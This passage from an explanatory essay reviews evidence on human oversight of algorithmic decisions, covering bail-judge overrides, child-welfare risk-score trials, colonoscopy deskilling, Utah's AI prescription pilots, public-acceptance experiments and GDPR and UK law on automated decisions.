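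*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to about 758,000 New York City bail cases. In its simulations, an algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the only risk New York law told judges to consider. The figures also depend on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved, based on released defendants with similar records, so they are less certain than the comparison between lenient and strict judges.

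To see where the judges went wrong, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. The results suggested that judges often responded to noise as if it were useful information.

The study compares judges alone with an algorithm alone, so it can't show whether the two would do better together. A judge who saw the algorithm's prediction might have done better than either alone, or might have ignored it. The study is also a simulation, and no court handed its decisions over to the algorithm.

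### When bail judges override an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied a court that had given its judges algorithmic risk scores since the mid-2000s. Their data run from October 2016 to March 2020. The algorithm recommended detaining roughly the riskiest 16% of defendants and releasing the rest. Judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They overrode about 12% of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations.

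A judge who releases more defendants will see more misconduct than a stricter judge, even if both predict it equally well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

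Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so no one knew how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to its roughly 60 judges more or less at random, which made it possible to extrapolate. For example, judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants might see misconduct from 10% of those released, judges who release 90% might see 12%, and judges who release 95% might see 13%. If the trend continued, releasing all of them would lead to misconduct from 14%. The real calculations are more elaborate, but several ways of extrapolating gave similar results.

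On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among people released by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked cases to override at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the journal version of the paper.

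The better judges were hard to identify. They were similar to the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants with similar observable characteristics.

The better and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used facts the algorithm left out. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on things that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. After a defendant in another case committed a serious violent crime while on release, these judges began jailing more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in results.

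Giving most of these judges the final say made decisions less accurate, according to the override condition from the formal models. The study doesn't show how the judges would have done without the algorithm, so it isn't evidence for or against augmentation. A court could try to let only judges with good records override the algorithm, but that would treat defendants differently depending on their judge, and a judge's record takes years to build.

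The judges had little chance to learn anything the algorithm's designers didn't already have on file. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted under five minutes. The prosecutor almost never attended, and the judge typically asked no questions. The comparison is therefore a fair test of what these judges added, though it is weak evidence of what a judge could add after hearing a defendant properly.

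Similar results exist outside the courts. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires. They also cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't apply.

### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

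In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave a judge an algorithm's advice on bail in a randomly chosen half of cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first report of the trial, calls it the first field experiment of its kind. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and nine facts about his criminal history to estimate the risks that he will miss court, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns these estimates into a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release him on his signature.

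The fullest analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, September 2025), covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

| Judge's decision and algorithm's recommendation | Cases without the advice | Cases with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both for release | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Judge for release, algorithm for bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
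| Judge for bail, algorithm for release | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Both for bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The algorithm's advice had a small effect on the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with it in about 70% of cases without seeing it and 76% after seeing it.

To find out whether the advice made the decisions more accurate, Ben-Michael and colleagues used a neat piece of arithmetic. A judge can make two kinds of mistake. She can release someone who then commits a crime, which is visible, or require bail from someone who would have behaved well, which is not. But the number of unnecessary bail orders equals the number of defendants who would behave well if released, minus the number she released who did behave well. The first of these numbers is unknown, but because chance decided which cases came with advice, it should be the same in both groups. It therefore cancels out when one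 group's errors are subtracted from the other's:

$$\text{change in errors} = \text{change in released who reoffend} - \text{change in released who behave well}$$

Suppose that of 1,000 cases decided without advice, 150 people are released and reoffend, and 600 are released and behave well. With advice, 140 are released and reoffend, and 600 are still released and behave well. The advice has prevented 10 errors, even though nobody knows how many bail orders were unnecessary in either group.

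In the actual trial, the advice did not significantly change errors of either kind. So there was no augmentation, and therefore no complementarity, which requires augmentation.

Comparing the judge with the algorithm alone was harder, because the algorithm never set bail itself. We know what happened when the judge released someone for whom the algorithm recommended bail, but not what would have happened if she had followed the algorithm's recommendation to release someone for whom she required bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results the algorithm could have had. Even allowing for this uncertainty, it would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. The two did not clearly differ in how often they released people who went on to commit crimes.

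Whether the judge or the algorithm did better overall depends on how bad each mistake is. For new crimes, the judge was clearly better if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing somebody who reoffends. Below that, the data don't settle the question, and no weighting in the range tested made the algorithm clearly better. For violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues put the threshold at only 0.35 in a 2024 preprint. Many people would consider a new crime worse than an unnecessary bail order, and with that weighting the data on non-violent crime don't show whether the judge was better.

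The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open language model, to decide from the same facts. It too required bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. This is weak evidence about current AI, because Llama 3 is old and was given only a short list of facts.

The Wisconsin trial and the study by Angelova and colleagues measured different things, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only whether judges or the algorithm ranked defendants better by risk. In Wisconsin the algorithm would have required bail in 36% of cases, compared with about 25% for the judge. It may have done badly because its cutoff was too low, in which case a higher cutoff would help. The trial also provides little evidence about judges in general because, as *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) points out, it evaluated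 only one.

### Calls about children at risk

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year. Staff have minutes to decide which families to investigate, and they can't investigate all of them. Several counties now use an algorithm that predicts from past records how likely a child is to end up in foster care.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused the system to show call workers some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores shown with the correct ones. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could do this because they had other information about the family, including what the caller had said.

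This is good evidence that people can catch some of an algorithm's mistakes, and it doesn't require knowing what would have happened to each child. But it doesn't show complementarity, which also depends on how often the workers rejected correct scores.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared investigation rates for Black and white children in the same county. Following the algorithm alone would have led to a rate 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. In the workers' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. Workers said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's limits. The study does not show whether the children were safer, so the smaller gap does not establish that the workers made better decisions. But it does counter the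 common worry that human discretion always makes an algorithm's decisions less fair.

Grimon and Mills provide the strongest field evidence for complementarity so far. Their randomised trial covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and had to agree on whether to investigate. For a random half of households, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. Grimon and Mills then counted the children's hospital visits across the state, whether or not the agency had investigated. This avoids the problem of missing outcomes, because the two groups were initially alike and the hospitals recorded harm to both.

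Children whose teams could see the score had fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with abuse and neglect. The combined index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from an average of 0.17 per child, though this result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An earlier version of the paper put that fall at 29%. The share of children with extremely high harm fell by 60%, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. The results are fairly good evidence that the teams did better with the score than without it.

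The teams chose different children to investigate at each level of risk. Oddly, they did not investigate more families, nor did they investigate children with high scores more often than before. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more time to think about the new report. The teams' notes offer some support for this. When the score was available, the teams were more likely to write about siblings, custody and changes in the family. Nearly all of the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

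An algorithm-only group would have been illegal, because state law requires an investigation for some allegations whatever the family's history. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the algorithm would have done alone:

1. They sorted the children whose teams had no score by the algorithm's prediction, and assumed that it would investigate the riskiest 30%, the same share as the workers.
2. Where the algorithm and the workers agreed, they used the child's actual hospital record.
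3. Where the workers had investigated and the algorithm would not have, they assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm.
4. Where the algorithm would have investigated and the workers had not, they tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation would have helped.

The third assumption favours the algorithm. Even so, workers with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone under realistic assumptions, though the difference was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm were complementary. This is probably right, since the comparison favoured the algorithm, but nobody has observed how the algorithm would perform by itself.

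The algorithm also lacked information that the workers had. They heard the current allegation read aloud, but the algorithm did not use it, so it could not distinguish a report of a broken arm from a report of a missed dental appointment. Grimon and Mills suggest that keeping some information from an algorithm can help people work with it, because they then know what they have to contribute. That may be a good way to design an adviser, but it is a poor argument for leaving the decision with people, since a system that could also read the report might need them much less.

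The trial's results on fairness were mixed. Without the score, teams were much more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other low-risk children, and with it the gap largely disappeared. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Relying on the algorithm alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did, with no sign that this would have made those children safer.

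A newer trial in Northampton County, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), also found that a score helped. It randomised 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The trial found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. The summary of the results compares supervisors with and without the score, which tests only whether the score improves human decisions.

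In this trial the supervisors acted on high scores, whereas the Colorado teams did not. The outcome measured was also different. Reports depend on who notices a child and decides to call, and Grimon and Mills found no significant change in reports even though hospital visits fell. Still, two randomised trials in different agencies found that people made better decisions with an algorithm's help, which the bail studies cannot show.

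### What happens to the human's skills

Keeping a human in charge is often meant as a backup in case the AI fails or makes a mistake, but the backup is less useful if people lose their skills while working with the AI.

The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. The centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen, then used it for some colonoscopies and not for others, depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines the colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after the system was introduced.

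Before the doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they started using it, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. If the two groups of patients were similar, about 60 more people in every 1,000 left with an adenoma that the doctors would previously have found. Missed growths don't appear in the records, so the comparison relies on averages and nobody can tell which patients were affected.

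When using the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was a higher rate than they achieved without it during the same period, but no higher than before they started using it. A study that began after they started would have concluded that the AI helped, and would have missed the possibility that it was partly making up for a decline it had caused.

The study was observational, and the centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They might instead have got used to waiting for the highlight and looked less carefully on days without it, a habit that would be easier to reverse. Patients examined on those days would be worse off in either case.

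If the decline is real, a hospital can't assume that doctors will stay as good at correcting the AI as they were at first. A trial might find that doctors' overrides help in the first month, and the hospital might then give doctors the final say for years while their overrides gradually get worse. Regular practice without AI could help, but some patients would then be treated without its assistance. Letting the AI decide alone wouldn't solve the problem, because the hospital would still need someone who could make the decisions competently when the system broke down.

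### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah regulators have begun to transfer final authority to an AI in stages. The first pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers prescription renewals. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that a human doctor must write the first prescription and that the pilot excludes painkillers, injectable drugs and ADHD drugs. Physicians check the AI's output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression.

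A second pilot, which began in October 2026, lets an AI issue *new* prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes it in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI, made by Nolla Health, can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Human control loosens as the number of patients grows:

| Patients | Doctor's role | Who has final authority |
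|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect | Doctor |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | AI |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | AI |

The important change comes after the 100th patient, when a doctor may still find a mistake, but only after the patient has the prescription. Prescribing an acne cream is a low-stakes decision, so it is a sensible place to start, but regulators could use the same steps for more dangerous drugs.

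Doctors would then need to review more cases. If they find no serious errors in 100 cases, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%. After 500 clean cases, the limit is about 0.6%. A 0.6% rate of serious errors may be acceptable for acne but would be alarming for a blood thinner. Reviewers may also miss errors that don't show up in the file, for instance if a patient described her rash badly and the treatment didn't work.

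The stages don't by themselves compare the AI with doctors, who also make prescribing errors. To learn whether the change improves care, Utah could randomly assign some patients to a doctor and others to the AI and follow both groups. It would also need to count the patients who would otherwise have gone untreated because they couldn't afford or find a doctor, since reaching them is one of the main arguments for the pilots.

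It isn't clear who would be responsible for a mistake. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said courts had not yet settled whether Doctronic takes on the same responsibility in the renewal pilot. The company says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Regulators could make accepting liability a condition of moving to the next stage.

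### Why real decisions differ from experiments

In laboratory studies, when an AI was better at the task than the people who had the final say, those people usually made its results worse. The bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues also made the AI's results worse, but the Colorado social workers apparently did not.

The most obvious difference is whether the person has information the AI lacks. In many experiments, both see the same facts, so the person has little to add. The Colorado workers knew what the caller had just reported, which could include a rare fact that justifies overriding the algorithm (a "broken-leg" case). The bail judges mostly had a report that overlapped heavily with the algorithm's data, and most of them misused what little else they had. A field setting doesn't help by itself if the decision-maker learns nothing new there.

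Experience could help judges and social workers decide better than volunteers in half-hour experiments, because the professionals handle far more cases. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that people who learn the odds in a task through repeated experience make decisions close to what probability theory recommends, while people who only read a description of the task do not. However, judges get no feedback when they jail too many people.

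Incentives also differ, since a volunteer may lose a small bonus for a wrong answer, while a judge may lose her career if she releases someone who then commits a murder. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the judges' risk from making mistakes, since they could share the blame with the algorithm. If so, an algorithm can change a judge's decision without changing her beliefs about the defendant, and an experiment in which nobody faces blame would not detect this effect.

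Accountability may not always make people more careful, although reminders of responsibility seemed to do so for the physicians in Liu and Wu's experiment. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Voters can hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but not about a jailed one who would have done nothing wrong, so a judge who wants to keep her job has a reason to avoid mistaken releases but not mistaken detentions.

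## Surveys and experiments on what people accept

In a representative German survey conducted before ChatGPT's release, 73% of respondents opposed letting algorithms make decisions without a human check. One way to find out why people object is to tell them that the machine is more accurate than the person it would replace, since only those whose objection depends on performance should then change their minds.

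### When the machine is more accurate

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray used a story about a child called Jason who has been hit by a car. He will probably be paralysed for life without an operation that has a 5% chance of killing him. Nobody can reach his parents, so either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp must decide whether to operate.

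When the doctor and the computer each had a success rate of 75%, only 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose it. For most participants, then, a large enough gain in accuracy outweighed any objection to the computer. The 7% figure may overstate the strength of the original objection, because participants gave up no accuracy by choosing an equally good doctor. The other 28% chose the doctor even though the doctor's decisions turned out badly five times as often. They may have had reasons unrelated to performance, or they may not have believed the numbers.

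Accuracy mattered much less when people saw only one decider. Bigman and Gray told another group that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, then described either the doctor or the computer, with a success rate of 75% or 95%. Participants rated how acceptable it was for this decider to make the choice on a scale from 1 to 5. The doctor averaged 2.94 and the computer 2.49, and the success rate made no detectable difference.

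Bigman and Gray take this as a sign that the aversion is hard to overcome. But the success rate didn't detectably change the doctor's ratings either, and almost everyone would prefer a doctor who is right 95% of the time to one who is right 75% of the time. People probably find it hard to use a percentage without another to compare it with. Separate ratings may still predict how people will react to news that a hospital has started using an AI, since such news often leaves out how well the doctors did.

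Their other experiments used the same scale, with about 210 to 240 people in each comparison:

| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery, and the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

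Some of the stories described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which could have turned people against it. Bigman and Gray therefore repeated the drone experiment without that description and got nearly the same gap (2.77 against 1.65).

People still preferred the human when the surgery succeeded, but this doesn't prove that their objection was unrelated to performance. One good result is weak evidence that a machine is reliable, so a participant could have been glad that Jason recovered and still thought the hospital took a foolish risk.

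### Losing confidence after a mistake

People can also be wrong about which decider makes fewer mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

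These participants had a financial incentive to want accurate forecasts. Their objection seems to have depended on performance but to have been based on a misreading of the evidence. A public record of success may therefore not win people over, because an honest record also includes the failures.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, later reported the opposite preference, for algorithmic over human judgement, and pointed out how readily people rely on search engines, spell-checkers and Netflix recommendations. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) notes that researchers now dispute whether people hesitate by default to use machine decisions. Some of the disagreement may come from the difference between advice that people can ignore, such as a film recommendation, and decisions they have to accept, such as a bail ruling.

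People seem more willing to accept an algorithm when they have some control over it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Their changes may make the forecasts worse, for the same reason that doctors' overrides often do, but small changes may do less harm than refusing to use the algorithm at all.

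### A human, or what humans usually provide

If people worry about more than errors, they might want a human decision-maker for its own sake, or something that humans usually provide, such as compassion, discretion or a chance to be heard. A machine might be able to provide some of these.

Bigman and Gray's participants thought that machines could barely feel and had a limited ability to think, and these beliefs statistically accounted for much of the gap in ratings. People applied the same standard to humans. A colonel ordering a drone strike got higher ratings if the story described him as good at thinking (3.27 against 2.71) or as capable of feeling (3.24 against 2.76). But giving HealthComp an expressive voice and having it say it could feel emotions did not make it significantly more acceptable. Few people were convinced, since they still rated its capacity for feeling at only 1.95 out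 of 5.

Discretion may matter more in moral decisions than in others. Research by Berkeley Dietvorst and Daniel Bartels, reported by the business school Chicago Booth, suggests that people expect an algorithm to maximise one outcome. Many are happy with that when they want directions but object when a decision involves a moral trade-off, which they think humans handle better.

Another experiment, run in early 2020, tested the value of discretion with real money. Students at a technical university worked in pairs on a dull computer task, and chance doubled one partner's earnings. Other students had each chosen a rule for dividing the total, such as equal shares or pay according to work done, and a lottery had selected one of those rules. Without knowing which rule it was, each worker could pay 10 cents to choose who would apply it:

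| Options | Paid for the human | Paid for the computer | Paid for neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human free to switch to another rule, or a computer that could not | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| A human who would lose all his pay (€10) by switching, or a computer that could not | 14% | 19% | 67% |

More than half the workers paid to have a human decide when he could use discretion, but most wouldn't pay 10 cents for one who had a strong reason just to apply the rule.

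If the workers hoped for mercy, they would rarely have received it. Only 4 of the 20 humans who could switch freely did, and all four returned to the rule they had chosen at the start, before they knew anything about the workers. They were applying their own idea of fairness more than responding to the particular workers. With about 60 workers in each version and only a few euros at stake, the experiment can't show that people never value having a human decide for its own sake. A defendant facing ten years in prison might care a great deal about having a human pass sentence, even one who had no choice about its length.

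### Human and robot judges

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested the common assumption that having your day in court means having a human listen to you. Each of the 1,710 American participants read one story about a man called John Smith. Depending on the version, he wanted a $2,500 refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and he always lost. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to follow. In a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions.

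On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, replicated the result with a gap of 0.58 points. In the first experiment, the gap was not significantly larger for the prison sentence than for the camera, which is surprising if people object mainly to machines making moral judgements.

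The average fairness ratings in the larger experiment were:

| Who decided on bail | No hearing | Hearing | Reasoning hard to follow | Reasoning easy to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.59 | 4.95 | 4.60 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 | 4.06 | 4.32 |

A hearing and understandable reasoning each made both human and algorithmic decisions seem fairer, so the gap between a human and an algorithm offering the same procedure did not shrink. But an algorithm that provided both was rated about as fair as a human who provided neither. Henning and Langenbach, in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, likewise found that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. The comparison between an algorithm that offers more and a human who offers less could matter for parking fines or small benefit claims, where a human may have time only to read the file and a machine could give everyone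 a hearing. It is a weaker argument for replacing a judge who already holds hearings and explains her decisions.

Chen and colleagues also asked people what they believed about each decider, to find out why they thought the human was fairer. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap in fairness ratings, and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. The belief that the decider understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and the belief that John had a good chance to speak for only 2%. These percentages rest on the strong assumption that nothing unmeasured affected both people's beliefs and their fairness ratings. If they are roughly right, more than half of the objection was about how well the algorithm would do the job.

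The bail story said that both the human and the algorithm could predict risk "to a very high degree of accuracy", yet people still thought the algorithm was less accurate. Telling people that a machine is accurate is not enough to convince them. Some of the 28% who kept Dr Jones may therefore have doubted the machine's accuracy, which would make their objection performance-dependent.

### A human with the last word

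People find AI much more acceptable when a human has final authority. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about a patient's operation, 4 chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 64 chose the doctor with the computer's advice.

A human with final authority may not have to do much for people to see a decision as fair. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 people, some of whom read about a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept final authority. This arrangement eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions, even when the human barely checked the recommendation. A smaller 2026 experiment with 264 people also found that people judged such decisions about as fair as purely human ones.

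This result seems to conflict with the finding that most of the students would not pay for a human who was unlikely to change anything. The students knew that the human would lose all his pay if he departed from the rule. People who read about a judge glancing at a recommendation may assume that she would still notice a serious mistake, though the experiments on automation bias suggest that she often would not. The students also had to pay for their choice, while survey participants can approve of a human judge for free.

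The 2026 paper calls the danger *human-washing*, meaning that token oversight can make a flawed algorithm look legitimate. A court could win public approval cheaply by hiring a judge to glance at each recommendation. The public might not notice that the judge had formal authority but very little real authority.

Adding a judge closed the gap completely for White and conservative participants, but only partly for Black liberals. This may be because a judge's involvement is less reassuring to people who expect judges to treat them unfairly.

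### Choosing between equally accurate AIs

Some surveys rule out accuracy as a reason by making every option equally accurate. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing for AI that mirrors human reasoning, asked 150 Americans to choose between three kinds of AI:

- One could not accurately report how it reached its answers.
- One reported its reasoning accurately, but the reasoning could feel foreign to human ways of thinking.
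- One reported its reasoning accurately and approached problems as a thoughtful, informed person would.

People were asked to choose between a humanlike AI and one with unfamiliar reasoning for 16 tasks. A clear majority chose the humanlike AI for five, including advising on moral dilemmas, deciding bail, choosing military targets, and deciding which dying patients should get scarce ventilators or kidney transplants. People leaned towards the AI with unfamiliar reasoning for tasks such as fixing software or flagging credit card fraud.

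Participants also imagined running a hospital that used AI to allocate kidneys when short-staffed. Most said high accuracy was essential. More than a quarter said it was essential for the AI to decide much as they would with enough time and information, and about another quarter said this was very desirable. When they ranked systems, their first choice had humanlike reasoning that they could understand and adjust. Their second was a humanlike system they could not adjust, ahead of an adjustable one with unfamiliar reasoning, so they seem to have cared more about how the AI reasoned than about being able to change it.

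None of these questions offered a human decider, so the survey can show that people care about more than accuracy when choosing between AIs, but not whether they would object to AI as such. It also can't show how much accuracy they would give up for a humanlike system, because that system was no less accurate. The wording probably favored the humanlike system, since "thoughtful" and "informed" sound more positive than "foreign." Some participants may still have been thinking about performance, because familiar reasoning makes it easier to predict when an AI will fail.

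### Opinions that change, and why they matter

Experience can change people's opinions in either direction. Dietvorst and colleagues found that watching an algorithm make mistakes made people less willing to use it, but other experiments have found that people are more willing to let computers make a particular type of moral decision if they have seen computers do so before. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants had probably never talked to a machine that could discuss Jason's case, and people who now use AI every day might answer differently.

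Answers may also depend on what people expect to gain. Bigman and Gray describe a 2016 study in which people wanted self-driving cars to save as many lives as possible, but wanted a car they were riding in to save them. Bigman and Gray's own participants judged what should happen to other people. A patient who could see an AI today or a specialist in eight months might be much keener on the AI than they were, while a defendant with a long record might prefer a judge who could take pity on him.

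Nearly all of these experiments studied North Americans or Europeans. In one European survey, 64% said they would feel uneasy if computers made decisions about them and would prefer humans to do it. This result can't be compared directly with the American ones because the questions were different. Bigman and Gray suggest that people in Japan might be more accepting because robots are more familiar there, but they did not test this.

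A system can fail if the public rejects it, although public acceptance doesn't make it legitimate. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia point to research showing that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, so defendants who consider a robot judge unfair might be less likely to comply with its orders.

The same could happen in medicine. Suppose an AI recommends the right treatment for 95 patients out of 100 and doctors do so for 85, but only 80% of patients follow the AI's advice, while 95% follow a doctor's. About 76 patients would then get the right treatment if the AI decided, and 81 if doctors did. The hospital would have a performance-dependent reason to let doctors decide, which would disappear if patients came to trust the AI as much as they trust doctors.

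## What the law requires and what human sign-off delivers

Many laws require a human somewhere in the decision process but leave it unclear how much that person has to do. Even a judge who only glances at an algorithm's recommendation can make the algorithm's decisions look fair to the public.

These laws give effect to a *right to a human decision*, a claim to have a person make, or be able to review, a decision about oneself. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed it. The paper distinguishes three versions:

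- Under a right to *contest*, the AI decides, and the person affected can take the result to a human reviewer.
- Under a right to *opt out*, she can have a human decide instead of the AI.
- Under an *exclusion*, machines may not make decisions of a certain kind, whether or not anyone objects.

Unlike a right to contest, an exclusion also protects people who never learn that an AI might have decided their case.

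### Opting out

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data-protection law, gives people a right to avoid decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016). But a company may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary or if the person explicitly consents, and a government may authorise automation by law. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person loses the right to avoid the automated decision, but the company must still let them ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

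The word "solely" leaves another gap. If software recommends refusing a loan and a bank employee clicks to confirm, a human has made the final decision, and Jotwell notes that Article 22 does not cover such decisions. *When is a decision automated?*, a study of migration and asylum systems, finds that legal definitions fit poorly where software assists officials without replacing them. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) called Article 22 "an unenforceable second-class right" in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*.

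A German case has since narrowed the gap. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA gave her only a general outline when she asked how it had calculated the score. It argued that it merely supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, Article 22 applies only to a decision about an individual that is solely automated and has legal or similarly significant effects. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, so the court had to decide whether a score can be a decision. It held that a score can be one if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that a poor score led to a refusal "in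 almost all cases", and that treating the score as mere preparation would risk letting companies get around the law. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which protects people even if they don't object.

The lender had only formal authority over the loan, and the court in effect looked at who had real authority. It set no threshold for how strongly a lender must draw on a score, and setting one would be hard. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that a human is rubber-stamping, since the judge in the Wisconsin trial usually agreed with the algorithm even without seeing its advice. To identify rubber-stamping, a court would need some idea of what the lender's staff would have decided without the score.

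The rule may also change. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025. In *Digital rulebook* (2026), the Council of the EU announced that national governments had agreed on a negotiating position on the EU's data-protection rules.

### Contesting

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which mostly turned the right to avoid an automated decision into a right to challenge it afterwards. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have generally been free to automate significant decisions, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data such as health records. Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

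These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision came from profiling, and ministers can settle particular kinds of case by regulation. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if no human had an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence it, so even an unused veto would take a decision outside the rule.

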